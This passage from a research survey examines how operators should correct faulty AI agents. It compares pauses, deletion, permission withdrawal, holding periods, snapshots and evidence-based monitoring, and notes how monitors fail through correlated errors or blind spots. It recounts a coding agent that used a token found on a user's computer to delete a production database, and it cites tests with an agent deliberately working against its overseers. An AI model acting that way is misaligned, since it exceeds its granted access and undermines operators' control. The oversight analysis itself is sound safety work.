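Pausing an agent does not repair it, so an operator that restarts it under the same conditions should expect the same fault. Hiremath (2026), in *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization*, studied this on a simulated platform where harmful content spreads through a network. In the main experiment, the network had 250 points, and the platform received reports of harm 50 steps late. Hiremath introduced a content item for 500 steps, withdrew it for 200, reset the visible state of the network, and introduced the same item for another 500. The software that controlled the content's release could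 not learn between the two rounds.

In one comparison, this software had access to the record of past harm, but the platform spread content as before. The second outbreak peaked at 0.98 times as many points as the first. Hiremath also proves that the two outbreaks are the same on average if neither the software's behaviour nor the platform's response to it changes.

Hiremath then made the platform steer content away from the parts of the network where harm had occurred. With a permanent record of harm, the second peak fell to 0.33 of the first, and the platform kept 82% of its normal reward. With a record that slowly faded, the second peak was 0.38 of the first. When Hiremath switched off the steering for the second round only, the ratio went back up to 0.91.

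This is good evidence that a restriction has to outlast the conditions that cause the harm, but much weaker evidence that it should be permanent. A slowly fading restriction achieved nearly as much, though the fading has to be slow enough. Hiremath considers records that keep between 95% and 99.9% of their strength at each step. Over the 200-step gap, the slowest-fading record would keep 82% of its strength, while the fastest-fading would lose almost all of it.

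Hiremath argues that permanent restrictions become too strict after conditions change, and suggests time limits with regular re-evaluation. The main experiment did not measure this effect, because it brought back the same content on the same network. Hiremath also warns that lasting restrictions entrench mistakes when the report of harm was wrong or misidentified the part of the system responsible. This objection is serious for an insurer whose alarms are wrong 85% of the time.

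The paper is an unfinished draft whose reference list still contains a note to the author. Its permanent measure also left the software intact and only made some destinations harder to reach, which is closer to withdrawing a permission than to deleting a model.

### Switching a correction on and off

An operator that pauses an agent at an alarm and restarts it when the alarms stop may repeat this cycle without fixing the fault. A paused agent merges no accounts, so it triggers no alarms, and staff may think the problem has gone away. Suppose the fault is still there at every restart, each pause lasts 24 hours, and the company takes 22.7 hours to detect the fault and stop the agent again. The agent then spends about 49% of its time running with the fault. If the monitor cannot detect the fault and the company has to wait 30 days for a complaint, the figure is 97%.

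Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a related problem, in which a population of agents adapts to a regulator that reacts late. Let x be the share of agents that misbehave. In the mathematical version of the model, this share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C × p(x(t − Δ))]

Here a is what an agent gains by misbehaving, C is the cost of punishment and Δ is the regulator's delay. The chance of punishment, p, depends on how many agents were misbehaving at the earlier time t − Δ. Without a delay, misbehaviour settles at a steady level, x*, where the expected punishment cancels out the gain. With a long enough delay, the regulator is still punishing after misbehaviour has fallen and still lenient after it has risen, so the level keeps swinging. This starts at a critical delay of

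Δc = π / [2ka × x*(1 − x*)(1 − a/C)]

k measures how abruptly the regulator moves from tolerance to punishment. A system with a higher k can generally tolerate less delay. A pause is about as abrupt as a correction can be, so an operator with slow monitoring should be wary of relying on pauses alone.

Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network, with 50 runs for each combination of delay and agent type. The table gives the share of runs that ended in what Itkin calls runaway.

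| Delay in steps | Agents that ignore the alarm | Agents that react only to the latest alarm | Agents that learn from past punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

A run counted as runaway if the share of agents choosing the most extreme behaviour rose above 40% at some point in its second half. The term sounds worse than what happened, since the average share over that half never exceeded 30% in these runs. In a separate test with learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, runaway occurred in 16% of runs with the most gradual response and 64% with the most abrupt.

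*Selective Control under Noisy Perception*, Itkin's (2026) companion paper, adds a classifier that sometimes mislabels what agents produce. Itkin combined seven delays with four levels and types of labelling error, in 1,400 runs. Runaway occurred in 6% of runs at delays of up to 4 steps, 16% at 6 steps and 30% at 8, and labelling errors barely changed these figures. Itkin also gave each run a damage score based on missed dangerous activity, wrongly suppressed useful activity and a penalty for applying control. Frequent false alarms roughly doubled this score, from about 0.043 to 0.092, and the increase was about the same at every delay.

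Itkin concludes that delay and labelling errors are separate problems that need separate solutions. This result is probably due in part to the model's design. Mislabelling affects how harshly the regulator treats particular agents, but the general alarm is based on what the agents have done. The alarm can therefore be late but never false. The insurer's alarms are often both late and false, so the insurer cannot assume that fixing one problem would leave the other unchanged.

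The simulations give some support to the worry about switching, but neither tested a permanent correction. Agents that ignored the alarm never caused runaway, which suggests that an AI system would not produce swings in this way unless it adapts to its operator. At the insurer, the cycle comes from staff who wrongly take silence to mean that the problem has been fixed. Itkin recommends faster and more gradual responses, and an operator could also set a minimum waiting period before each restart. Deletion would end the cycle too, but the operator would lose much more if the agent was sound.

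### How permanent removal can fail

Permanent removal may not stop the harm either. In the broker example, the average loss is 11.1 lower with removal than with a pause, and there is a fault 15.4% of the time. Removal is therefore worse than a pause if it leaves harm of more than about 72 when there is a fault (11.1 / 0.154).

Copied weights could easily cause that much harm, because anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can run it. Suppose a broker's employee has kept a copy that the recall does not reach, and it does 600 worth of harm. Even a 12% chance of this would cancel out the advantage of removal (0.12 × 600 = 72).

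Deletion also destroys evidence. While the company has the model, staff can give it old records, see which customers it confuses and test whether the training data caused the fault. After deletion, they have only the logs, which may be incomplete. A replacement trained on the same data may well have the same fault. Suppose a repeat would cost another 1,000, and studying the old model would have prevented it. The pause would then be a better choice than deletion if the chance of the fault returning were at least about 7%.

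Deleting the model may also leave the company unsure whether the alarm was right. The company would then learn less about how far to trust the monitor, which it needs to know to decide how to respond to the next alarm.

### Withdrawing a permission and keeping the model

The insurer could permanently withdraw the agent's permission to merge accounts and archive a copy of the model offline. Suppose every merge has to go through a customer database that the insurer controls. If the database rejects merge requests from the agent, the brokers' copies cannot merge accounts either, and a stolen copy can do so only if the thief has another way into the database. Withdrawing the permission may therefore affect more copies than a pause would, and staff can still study the archived model.

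Somebody would have to merge accounts by hand. If the withdrawal stops all the harm, it costs less than deletion as long as this manual work costs less than about 85 over the period the company would have used the agent. Above that, deletion costs less on these figures, which don't include the value of the evidence in the archive.

This arrangement meets many of the concerns on both sides, but "permanently" may mean only that the company has promised not to change its mind. If a manager can switch the permission back on, the company may still lift the restriction too early. The company could make this harder by removing the merge function from the database software, so that engineers would have to write it again. But the restriction would then also be harder to lift once the company had a sound agent, which is the over-restriction Hiremath warns about. A review on a fixed date, with independent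 approval for any change, would reduce both risks.

Withdrawing a permission does not help if the agent finds a workaround. It also does little when the danger is the information a model can provide. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, anyone with a copy can get those instructions, and an archive is one more copy that could be stolen. The case for deletion is strongest for such models, as long as the operator can still reach every copy.

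## The case for removing dangerous permissions in advance

Once a man has read a letter that tells him where his former partner now lives, no correction to the insurer's agent will help her. When harm is immediate and permanent, any correction comes too late, whether or not it is reversible. The insurer needed to act before the letter went out, for example by barring the agent from writing to an address it had just changed. Supporters of prevention argue that, for this kind of harm, operators should focus less on which correction to choose and more on what the system is able to do.

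### Gradual drift and sudden events

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) state this argument mathematically in a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper presents only their own views. It is mainly about what happens to banks and markets when many firms rely on agents built on the same model, but its chapter on monitoring considers a single agent, a set of monitors and an operator who acts on their reports.

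In their model, an agent can become unsafe gradually or all at once. A trading agent drifts gradually when its borrowing creeps up towards a limit. The operator can reverse this if it notices in time, and the average time to notice is

detection delay = Δ × [½ + ln(1/α) / D]

Here Δ is the time between checks, α is the tolerance for false alarms (a smaller α means fewer of them) and D is the amount of evidence each check provides. In the paper's example, the monitors check every 0.1 seconds, α is 0.001 and D is 0.2, so detection takes about 3.5 seconds. The operator needs another 0.05 seconds to react, which leaves plenty of time because the agent takes 20 seconds to drift to its limit. If the monitors checked only every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes. With the other figures unchanged, the monitors have to check at least every 0.57 seconds for the operator to react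 in time.

Speed doesn't help if the monitors measure the wrong thing. Nagaraj and Lee describe a coding agent whose monitors count destructive operations but don't record what each one affects. If the agent switches from deleting files in a scratch copy to deleting them in the main version, the count stays the same. More monitors of this kind would not help. Adding monitors also helps little when they share a source of error. If half of each monitor's error variance comes from a shared source, averaging five monitors reduces the variance to 60% of a single monitor's, and adding more can't reduce it below 50%.

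In the model, a sudden event, such as a payment leaving the bank, happens instantly and cannot be undone. These events occur at random, at a rate called the hazard.

### Why the monitor makes no difference

Suppose the hazard is constant at 0.1% a day. Divide the year into very short intervals. The agent gets through each one without an event with a probability slightly below 1, and multiplying all these probabilities together gives e^(−ΛT), where Λ is the hazard and T is the length of time. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

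P = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

Over a year, ΛT is 0.001 × 365 = 0.365, and P is about 31%. Halving the hazard reduces P to about 17%. To reduce P to 1%, the operator would have to cut the hazard to about 1/36 of its original value.

The formula doesn't include the monitor. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the hazard depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and that no correction made while the agent is running can change it. A runtime policy is a rule for turning the monitor's reports into corrections, so the probability of catastrophe is the same under every runtime policy, no matter how many monitors the operator has or how quickly the operator responds. Only prevention lowers the probability, because it takes the dangerous action away from the agent.

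The result follows almost entirely from the assumption, and Nagaraj and Lee openly present it as a corollary. They also ran a simulation in which the probability stayed within 0.004 of the formula's value across different monitors, alarm thresholds and levels of authority. But the simulation set the time of each catastrophe without reference to the operator's corrections, which made this agreement almost inevitable.

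They call their parameters illustrative. One of their examples is a coding agent that causes an irreversible event once a day on average, a rate no company would tolerate for long. They have not measured the hazard of any real system, or how much any preventive measure would reduce it. The 31% and 17% above likewise illustrate the formula and are not estimates of how dangerous real agents are.

### Events that come with a warning

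A paused agent sends no letters, so a pause seems to reduce the hazard. If the insurer ran its agent only every other day, the chance of a catastrophe over the year would fall from 31% to 17%, the same drop that halving the hazard would produce.

Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the event, and that the operator learns of the event only when it happens. This is true of events that come without warning, but many events follow a fault that has already begun to show. Suppose the insurer's agent never discloses an address when it works properly, but has a 2% chance of doing so in each hour that it is faulty. If the fault lasts 22.7 hours, the average delay calculated earlier for daily checks, the chance of a disclosure is about 36%. If hourly checks cut the delay to 8.6 hours, the chance falls to about 16%. Faster monitoring therefore prevents more than half of these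 disclosures, even though each one is instant and permanent.

Nagaraj and Lee consider a hazard that rises when the agent is faulty, but they assume that no correction can end the fault or change the hazard. This assumption is hard to accept if the operator can switch the agent off. Their result is best read as applying to a system that gives no useful warning before it acts.

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that serves car-rental businesses. The agent, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a single delete command, which Railway's system carried out at once (Abdelwahab,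 *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Someone watching might have noticed the agent pick up the token, but would probably have had very little time to stop the deletion.

### Holding periods

Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing anything customers deleted through its website, so they could change their minds. The agent had used a different route, which had no delay. Railway recovered the data, and Abdelwahab writes that the company has since extended the 48-hour wait to deletions made by software.

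A holding period is a fixed wait between an order and the moment it takes irreversible effect. During that wait the operator can cancel a dangerous action, which breaks Nagaraj and Lee's key assumption that such actions are instantaneous. They acknowledge this, but note that the operator gains control only as the holding period grows longer than the time the operator needs to detect the problem and react. They count holding periods as prevention, because the operator must build them into the system beforehand.

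They also count confirmation steps as prevention, so their result is narrower than it first appears. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system in which a separate program checks every action an agent proposes before it is carried out. In Fokou's own tests, the default version blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks. Many engineers would call this runtime monitoring. If it stopped the same share of the events in the example above, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 31% to about 0.4%, although accidental faults may be quite different from test attacks.

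The insurer has to hold letters for at least as long as it takes someone to stop the post after a fault begins. The table shows how often the insurer would stop the post before the first wrong letter left, assuming the agent writes that letter as soon as the fault begins. As before, each check independently catches 90% of faults, and review and action take 8 hours.

| Holding period | Stopped in time with daily checks | Stopped in time with hourly checks |
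|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 15% | over 99% |
| 24 hours | 60% | over 99% |
| 48 hours | 96% | over 99% |

With daily checks, a 24-hour hold is longer than the average delay but still fails 40% of the time, because many delays exceed 24 hours. The operator should therefore base the holding period on the longer delays. Even then, a hold does not help with faults the monitor cannot detect. It may even make them harder to find, because recipients cannot complain about letters they have not received.

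Real holding periods fail for the same reason. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (gcerdas16, 2026), a Railway customer asked to recover an online shop's database after deleting it by mistake. The 48-hour holding period had already passed, and a Railway employee replied that the data was gone. No AI was involved, but an operator who learns too late that an agent has deleted something would be in the same position.

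A holding period also has to cover every route to the dangerous action. In June 2026 another customer accidentally deleted a live project by typing a command. According to the reply in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres* (whoszsubham, 2026), deletions made by command or by software take effect immediately, and only deletions made on the website have the 48-hour wait. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's account from two months earlier. Whichever is right, a customer relying on the wait would want to test it on each route.

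Other companies use longer periods. Replit (2025), which runs a platform for building software, began keeping deleted databases for 7 days. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, waits 7 to 30 days before deleting an encryption key, with a default of 30, according to its *schedule-key-deletion* manual page. Nobody can use the key during this time, so anyone who still depends on it has a good chance of finding out before the loss is permanent.

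Holding every action would be expensive for a business that has to send letters and payments promptly. British payment firms may instead hold only suspicious payments, for up to four business days according to the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, which aims to minimise the effect on legitimate payments. But Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains that the firm must establish reasonable grounds for suspicion by the end of the next business day. A selective hold delays fewer payments than a general one, but a firm cannot use it if its monitor takes three days to notice a fraud.

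### Saving a copy before the agent acts

An operator can also make some actions reversible by saving a snapshot, a copy of whatever the agent is about to change. In Fokou's design, the system takes one before the agent overwrites or deletes a file, or writes to a database. If the action turns out to be harmful, the operator can restore the copy. Unlike a holding period, a snapshot doesn't make the agent wait. The operator still has to keep the snapshot for longer than it takes to discover the harm.

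Snapshots can restore only things the operator controls, so they can't undo sending a letter. Fokou therefore recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a tool that restores an agent's files but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. The tool also fails to restore a few things in the agent's workspace, such as empty folders and some file permissions.

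*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's working memory, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's changes to the world. It classes a sent email as compensable, because a second email can correct the first but cannot unsend it.

Restoring a snapshot can erase valid changes made after it was taken. If the insurer restored Monday's copy of its whole customer database to undo one wrong merge, it would also lose every address change made on Tuesday. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports a test of this on 300 tasks, each of which required undoing one change while keeping a later, valid one. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time. Smaller snapshots, covering only what the unwanted change affected, worked best when the exact earlier state was known and could be put back directly. The insurer would therefore do better to save the two customers' records before each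 merge than to rely on a nightly copy of the whole database.

Few researchers have built tools for undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes tools that only correct an agent's stored memory. Tools for reversing effects on the outside world were even rarer.

### What prevention costs

The main objection to prevention is that the dangerous permissions are often the useful ones. An insurer that forbids its agent to write to customers avoids the risk of harmful letters from it, but needs staff to write them instead. Fokou similarly complains that existing restrictions on agents' tools either require people to approve actions constantly, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent, or rely on fixed rules that cannot take account of context.

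Whether removing a permission is worth the lost usefulness depends on the hazard, which is usually unknown. Suppose a disclosed address would cost the insurer £1 million in total. If the hazard is 0.1% a day, the expected loss over a year is about £306,000, and if the permission is worth less than that, the company should withhold it. If the hazard is 0.001% a day, the expected loss is about £3,600, and the company should probably let the agent write its letters. An operator that cannot tell which case it is in has no firm basis for choosing.

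Prevention also requires someone to foresee the danger. The insurer gave its agent permission to change addresses and to write to customers, and neither permission looks alarming alone. The PocketOS agent could delete the database because the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Narrower tokens were available, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway did not make it obvious which one to choose. A company could carefully restrict its agent's own tools and still overlook a token stored on somebody's computer.

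One answer is to begin with no permissions and add only those a task requires. The company then does not have to imagine every way a permission might go wrong, though it still has to find every route by which the agent could gain that permission. Fokou's agent starts each task without tools and loads only the groups it needs, so an agent asked to summarise a document may be unable to delete anything. If a person must approve an action and nobody answers within five minutes, the system refuses it. During a holding period, by contrast, an action goes ahead unless somebody objects. Refusing by default is safer when people are slow to respond, but it blocks more legitimate work.

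The objection is much weaker for abilities whose misuse would plainly be catastrophic. If the harm in the example were £1 billion, even the lower hazard would give an expected loss of about £3.6 million a year, which is more than most single permissions are worth to an insurer. The operator therefore does not need a good estimate of the hazard. It also needs little foresight, because the danger is obvious from what the ability does. Often the operator can remove the ability and still keep most of its benefit. For example, an agent that tidies up databases has little need to delete one immediately and permanently, because a deletion that takes effect after 48 hours would free the same space.

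Operators should be careful about what they put in this category, since almost any permission could cause serious harm in some imaginable case. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish severe disruption from outcomes that are permanent for humanity, such as extinction, and insist that evidence of severe disruption does not establish permanence. Their threshold is far too high for an insurer, but the distinction is useful for harms of any scale. For example, the deletion at PocketOS looked permanent but turned out to be recoverable, while a disclosed address cannot be made secret again.

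### Whether prevention is reversible

Withdrawing a permission from a running agent is normally a reversible correction, because the operator can restore it. Withholding a permission before launch is just as easy to reverse, though it is not strictly a correction because the system is not yet deployed. An operator that allows only reversible corrections can therefore remove dangerous permissions in advance without breaking its rule. It has good reason to do so, because the rule gives it no other protection against instant, permanent harm.

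The insurer can also return a permission for a limited time. If it allowed its agent to write letters only during its busiest 30 days, a 0.1% daily chance of catastrophe would add up to about 3% over the year, compared with 31% if the permission lasted all year.

Removing a dangerous ability in advance is irreversible if the operator does it by retraining the model and does not keep the earlier version. If the ability depends on access to a tool or a database, the operator can remove that access instead, which gives the same protection and can be reversed.

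Operators could also apply holding periods to their own corrections. The insurer might block all use of its model and schedule it for deletion in 30 days, as AWS does with encryption keys. The insurer could cancel the deletion during those 30 days, which would protect a sound model from a hasty decision if evidence in its favour arrived in time.

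## The case for matching the correction to the evidence

An operator could keep every correction available and decide how much evidence each one requires. The insurer might then slow its agent down after one doubtful report, pause it after a clear alarm, and delete the model only when almost no doubt remains. Supporters see no reason to ban deletion, because an alarm that is probably wrong today may look almost certainly right by the end of the week. They need a reliable way to measure the evidence, and several research groups have tried to build one.

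### Adding up alarms

At the detection and false-alarm rates given earlier, an alarm from the insurer's monitor is 18 times as likely when there is a fault as when there is none (0.90 / 0.05). If the monitor's errors are independent from one check to the next, each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 18. The odds start at 1 to 99, and after n alarms in a row they are

odds = (1/99) × 18ⁿ

The table turns these odds into probabilities and applies the costs from the first example, in thousands of pounds.

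| Alarms in a row | Chance of a fault | Do nothing | Pause and investigate | Delete the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| 2 | 77% | 46 | 4 | 23 |
| 3 | 98% | 59 | 4 | 1.7 |

A pause is still the cheapest response after a second alarm. Deletion becomes cheaper only after a third, when the chance of a fault passes the 96% threshold. Even then, deletion saves just £2,300, because it avoids only a day's investigation. On these figures, a company that never deleted anything would lose very little.

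A check that raises no alarm is evidence against a fault. It multiplies the odds of a fault by about 0.105 (0.10 / 0.95), so the chance of a fault is 26% after an alarm, a clear check and a second alarm, compared with 77% after two alarms in a row. The company should therefore update the probability of a fault after every check instead of counting alarms.

### Alarms that share a cause

Independence is a strong assumption when the same program does all the checking. Suppose the program has trouble with hyphenated surnames, and the company has just imported a list full of them. Once it has raised one false alarm, it has a 50% chance of raising another at the next check. A further alarm is then only 1.8 times as likely from a faulty agent as from a sound one (0.90 / 0.50). The chance of a fault is 25% after two alarms and 37% after three. A manager who assumed the alarms were independent would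 be 98% sure of a fault after the third and would delete the model, but she would be wrong 63% of the time.

With errors this closely linked, the chance of a fault doesn't pass 96% until the tenth alarm. If false alarms repeated 90% of the time, as true ones do, further alarms would leave the chance at 15%. The company would probably learn more by having an employee phone the affected customers than it could from the program in a week.

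Collecting more alarms also takes time. With daily checks, the third alarm comes two days after the first. If a faulty agent has a 2% chance of disclosing an address each hour, it has a 62% chance of doing so in those two days if it keeps working. If the company pauses the agent, the program has no new work to check, so staff have to run the agent on copied records. When the errors are independent, a second check that raises no alarm ends most pauses after a day. Only 18% need a second day, so the average cost is about 4.7. Waiting for a tenth alarm would take nine days and cost 36. Hourly checks would be quicker, but checks an hour apart cover much the same work and are more likely to repeat the same mistakes.

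*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to count evidence that does not require independent steps. The method determines when to intervene in a single run of an AI agent, for example by stopping it or handing the task to a stronger model. At each step, software records simple facts, such as whether a tool has failed or the agent has repeated an earlier action. A search through past runs finds combinations of these facts that are common in runs that needed intervention and rare in the others. The signal X is 1 at any step where at least one of these combinations is present, and 0 otherwise.

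The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

exp(λX) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(λ))

p₀ is how often the signal may appear in a sound run, and λ sets how much each appearance counts. After a minimum number of steps, the monitor intervenes as soon as the evidence reaches 1/α. Suppose p₀ is 20%, exp(λ) is 4 and α is 10%, so the monitor intervenes at 10. A step with the signal multiplies the evidence by 2.5, and a step without it multiplies it by 0.625. Three signals in a row bring the evidence to 15.6, and the monitor intervenes. If one of four steps lacks the signal, the evidence is 9.8, and the run continues.

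In a sound run where the signal appears 20% of the time, the evidence doesn't grow on average (0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1). A quantity like this reaches 10, and triggers a false intervention, in at most 10% of sound runs. This holds even if the steps depend on one another, as long as the chance of a signal in a sound run never exceeds 20%, given everything that has happened so far. An insurer whose false alarms repeat half the time would have to set p₀ at 50%, and each alarm would then multiply the evidence by only 1.6. The method can allow for linked errors, but the company still has to find out how closely they are linked.

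Because Chen and colleagues learn the combinations and p₀ from the same past runs, their full guarantee also depends on how much leaving out one run would change the result. They assume that future runs do not differ systematically from past ones. An operator could easily break that assumption by updating the model or giving the agent a new kind of work.

In tests on software-repair tasks with a small coding model, Ministral 3 8B, the method cut the text the model processed by 34% and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.33% to 21.59%. It also intervened in 13.64% of the runs that did not need it. That may be tolerable when most outputs are wrong anyway and a mistaken intervention ends only one attempt. At the insurer, where 1% of checks find a faulty agent, about 7% of the alarms from a monitor with this false-alarm rate would be correct, even if it caught every fault.

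### Proving that a system is safe enough to run

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that escalates to stronger corrections when it cannot show that the system is safe, whether or not anyone has shown a fault. The controller supervises ordinary classification models, which can become less accurate when incoming data change, a problem known as drift.

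The controller works in four steps:

1. It compares recent inputs with a reference set and estimates what kind of drift, if any, has occurred. This needs few or no correct answers.
2. It picks recent cases at random and requests the correct answers, which arrive 50 steps later.
3. It calculates the error rate in this sample and adds a margin for chance. The total, U, is an upper limit on the error rate in a window of 1,024 cases.
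4. If U is at most 20%, the model keeps running, and the controller may make small adjustments. If U is higher, the controller hands cases to a fallback such as human review, then schedules a rollback. If the last rollback was too recent, it schedules retraining.

With 95% probability, the true error rate in the window never exceeds U. This guarantee depends on the random sampling and covers only an average over past cases. If the error rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the average over 1,024 cases would not pass 20% until the model had handled about 340 cases at the new rate.

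The margin for chance in a sample of n cases is at least

√[ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n]

where δ is 0.05. The controller requests up to 64 answers at a time, for which the margin is 0.30. Even 64 correct answers out of 64 would therefore fail to certify an error rate below 20%. By this formula the controller needs at least 173 cases without a single error, so it presumably has to reuse answers from earlier requests. An insurer that learns of wrong merges weeks later would often have too few answers to certify anything, and its agent would spend much of its time switched off.

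Lamaakal and colleagues tested the controller on three streams of images. One consisted of tissue scans from several hospitals, whose equipment and staining differ.

| Policy on the hospital stream | Safety violations | Steps to recover | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms but do nothing | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Adapt the model at every step | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Controller without the safety limit | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
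| Controller with the safety limit | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The full controller intervened unnecessarily in 10% of steps, compared with 16% without the safety limit and 82% for constant adaptation. When the correct answers took 100 steps to arrive instead of 50, recovery took 78 steps.

These results are inconsistent. The paper defines recovery time as the number of steps until the error rate falls back below the threshold, and counts a violation at every step above it. A recovery time of 62 steps should mean at least 62 violations, but the table shows zero. At least one of the two columns must measure something other than what the paper defines. The ranking of the policies may still be right, but the zero is not good evidence that the controller prevented all unsafe operation.

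Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, also limit an average, by making an agent more or less cautious after each action. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. A group of overseers, which may be weaker models or simple checks, scores the same actions along with a safe fallback such as doing nothing. An action's penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

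usefulness − λ × penalty

After each action, it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

The operator chooses α, the average loss it will accept, and η, the size of the adjustments. If α is 5% and η is 1, one harmful action with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95, and it takes 19 harmless actions to bring λ back down.

Adding up all the updates over T actions gives

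average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) / (ηT)

If λ cannot rise forever, the last term shrinks towards zero, and the average loss settles at or below α. This holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary has chosen. The fallback keeps λ from rising forever, because the agent always chooses it once λ is high enough, which stops the losses and brings λ back down.

The proof therefore requires a fallback that is always available and does little or no harm. The insurer's obvious fallback is to leave the merge to a human. But when the company paused its agent for a day, one customer lost a flat, so this fallback is less safe than the proof requires. The update also depends on the loss from each action. If a wrong merge comes to light through a complaint 30 days later, the agent is updating on noisy, late reports, and its level of caution is the one it should have had a month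 earlier.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on coding tasks and text-based games. In the coding tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them. In the games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations. The violation rate came close to the target in both. A target rate suits harms that the company can repair or pay for, such as wrong refunds. It is much less suitable for disclosed addresses, because the controller becomes more cautious only after a disclosure, and a 5% target permits a disclosure in one of every 20 actions.

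### What it costs to wait for better evidence

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) measured whether requiring more evidence before a correction helps when ordinary prediction models face drift. Their framework retrains a model only if a detector has flagged a change, correct answers have arrived for at least 70% of the training window, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector flags a change but either of the other conditions isn't met, the framework alerts a human and keeps the current model running.

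A retrained model then has to pass a trial. At first it handles 20% of cases, and later all of them, while the framework keeps the old model ready. The framework discards the new model and restores the old one if the new model does clearly worse than the old one, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data are corrupted. The new model replaces the old one permanently only if, in cases where exactly one of them is right, it is also the correct one often enough. The framework has no rollback after that point, so an operator who wanted one would have to archive the old model separately.

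The cause of a rollback determines how soon the model can be retrained. If the data were corrupted, the framework blocks retraining until 200 cases in a row are clean or a long waiting period ends. If the new model was poor, the waiting period is shorter, and an emergency override can end it early. The override requires a minimum wait, a severe fall in accuracy, enough correct answers and clean data. These thresholds are practical screens, and the framework does not guarantee a limit on wrong rollbacks.

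All this takes a long time. In the main experiments, correct answers arrived 800 cases late, and one full cycle of correction took about 6,390 cases from the start of the change:

(800 + 1,890) + (800 + 1,500) + (800 + 600) = 6,390

The three brackets cover collecting the training data and the two stages of the trial. If the insurer's agent merged 200 accounts a day, the cycle would last about 32 days, including 12 days of waiting for correct answers. The framework cannot finish adapting if the next change comes before the cycle ends.

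The researchers compared it with simpler policies on 13 data streams, eight of them real, covering subjects such as electricity, weather and flights. They wrote down six hypotheses before the main experiments, but the plan has no verifiable date, so they call the hypotheses "specified" rather than "registered". They registered some follow-up experiments before running them. The table gives the five hypotheses most relevant to an operator's decision.

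| Hypothesis | Finding |
|---|---|
| The framework beats every simpler policy in most cases | Not supported. Policies that retrain often did best when retraining was cheap. At higher costs the framework beat three simpler policies at once on 4 of 13 streams, each within a limited range of costs |
| Rollback prevents losses when data are corrupted | Not supported. In a registered follow-up, rollbacks took place, but policies that just retrained did better |
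| Alerts reduce needless retraining without lowering overall performance | Partly supported. The framework retrained before a real change one-eighth to one-third as often as a policy that obeyed every detector report, but it did worse overall on most of the streams with artificial changes |
| The two-stage trial reduces the cost of bad retraining | The evidence points the other way. In a registered follow-up, removing the trial improved results on 11 of 13 streams when retraining was cheap |
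| Separate waiting periods help the system recover after corrupted data | No effect on the planned stream. The benefit appeared only on a stream designed after the researchers had seen earlier results |

These findings count against evidence requirements that ignore the cost of a correction. In the comparison where removing the trial helped, retraining cost no more than one wrong prediction, so checking each new model carefully was hardly worthwhile. When retraining cost as much as 100 wrong predictions, the framework did better on average than the policy that obeyed every detector report in five streams, and better than constant retraining in six. One rival policy did account for the cost of retraining, and retrained only if the accuracy lost, multiplied by the number of cases expected before the next change, exceeded it. For example, a 5% loss over 2,700 cases means 135 extra errors, so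 retraining was worthwhile if it cost less than 135 wrong predictions. The framework's results against this policy were mixed.

Sadeghian and colleagues mostly used simple decision trees in this work, which are quick and cheap to retrain. An operator whose language model is expensive to retrain would be closer to the conditions in which the framework did well.

### Good detectors and harmful corrections

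A monitor can be good at recognising faults and still make matters worse if the correction it triggers does more harm than it prevents. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two AI models that control a simulated robot arm. They saved the complete state of the simulation at regular points in 1,562 attempts to move objects, then returned to those points and tried different responses. The resulting 128,340 alternative continuations let them observe what would have happened without a correction, which an operator can rarely do.

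Suppose every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. Stopping a doomed attempt saves the time it would have wasted, and stopping a good one wastes a restart and a further attempt. The two balance at a break-even false-alarm rate of

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [time saved per failed attempt / cost per false alarm]

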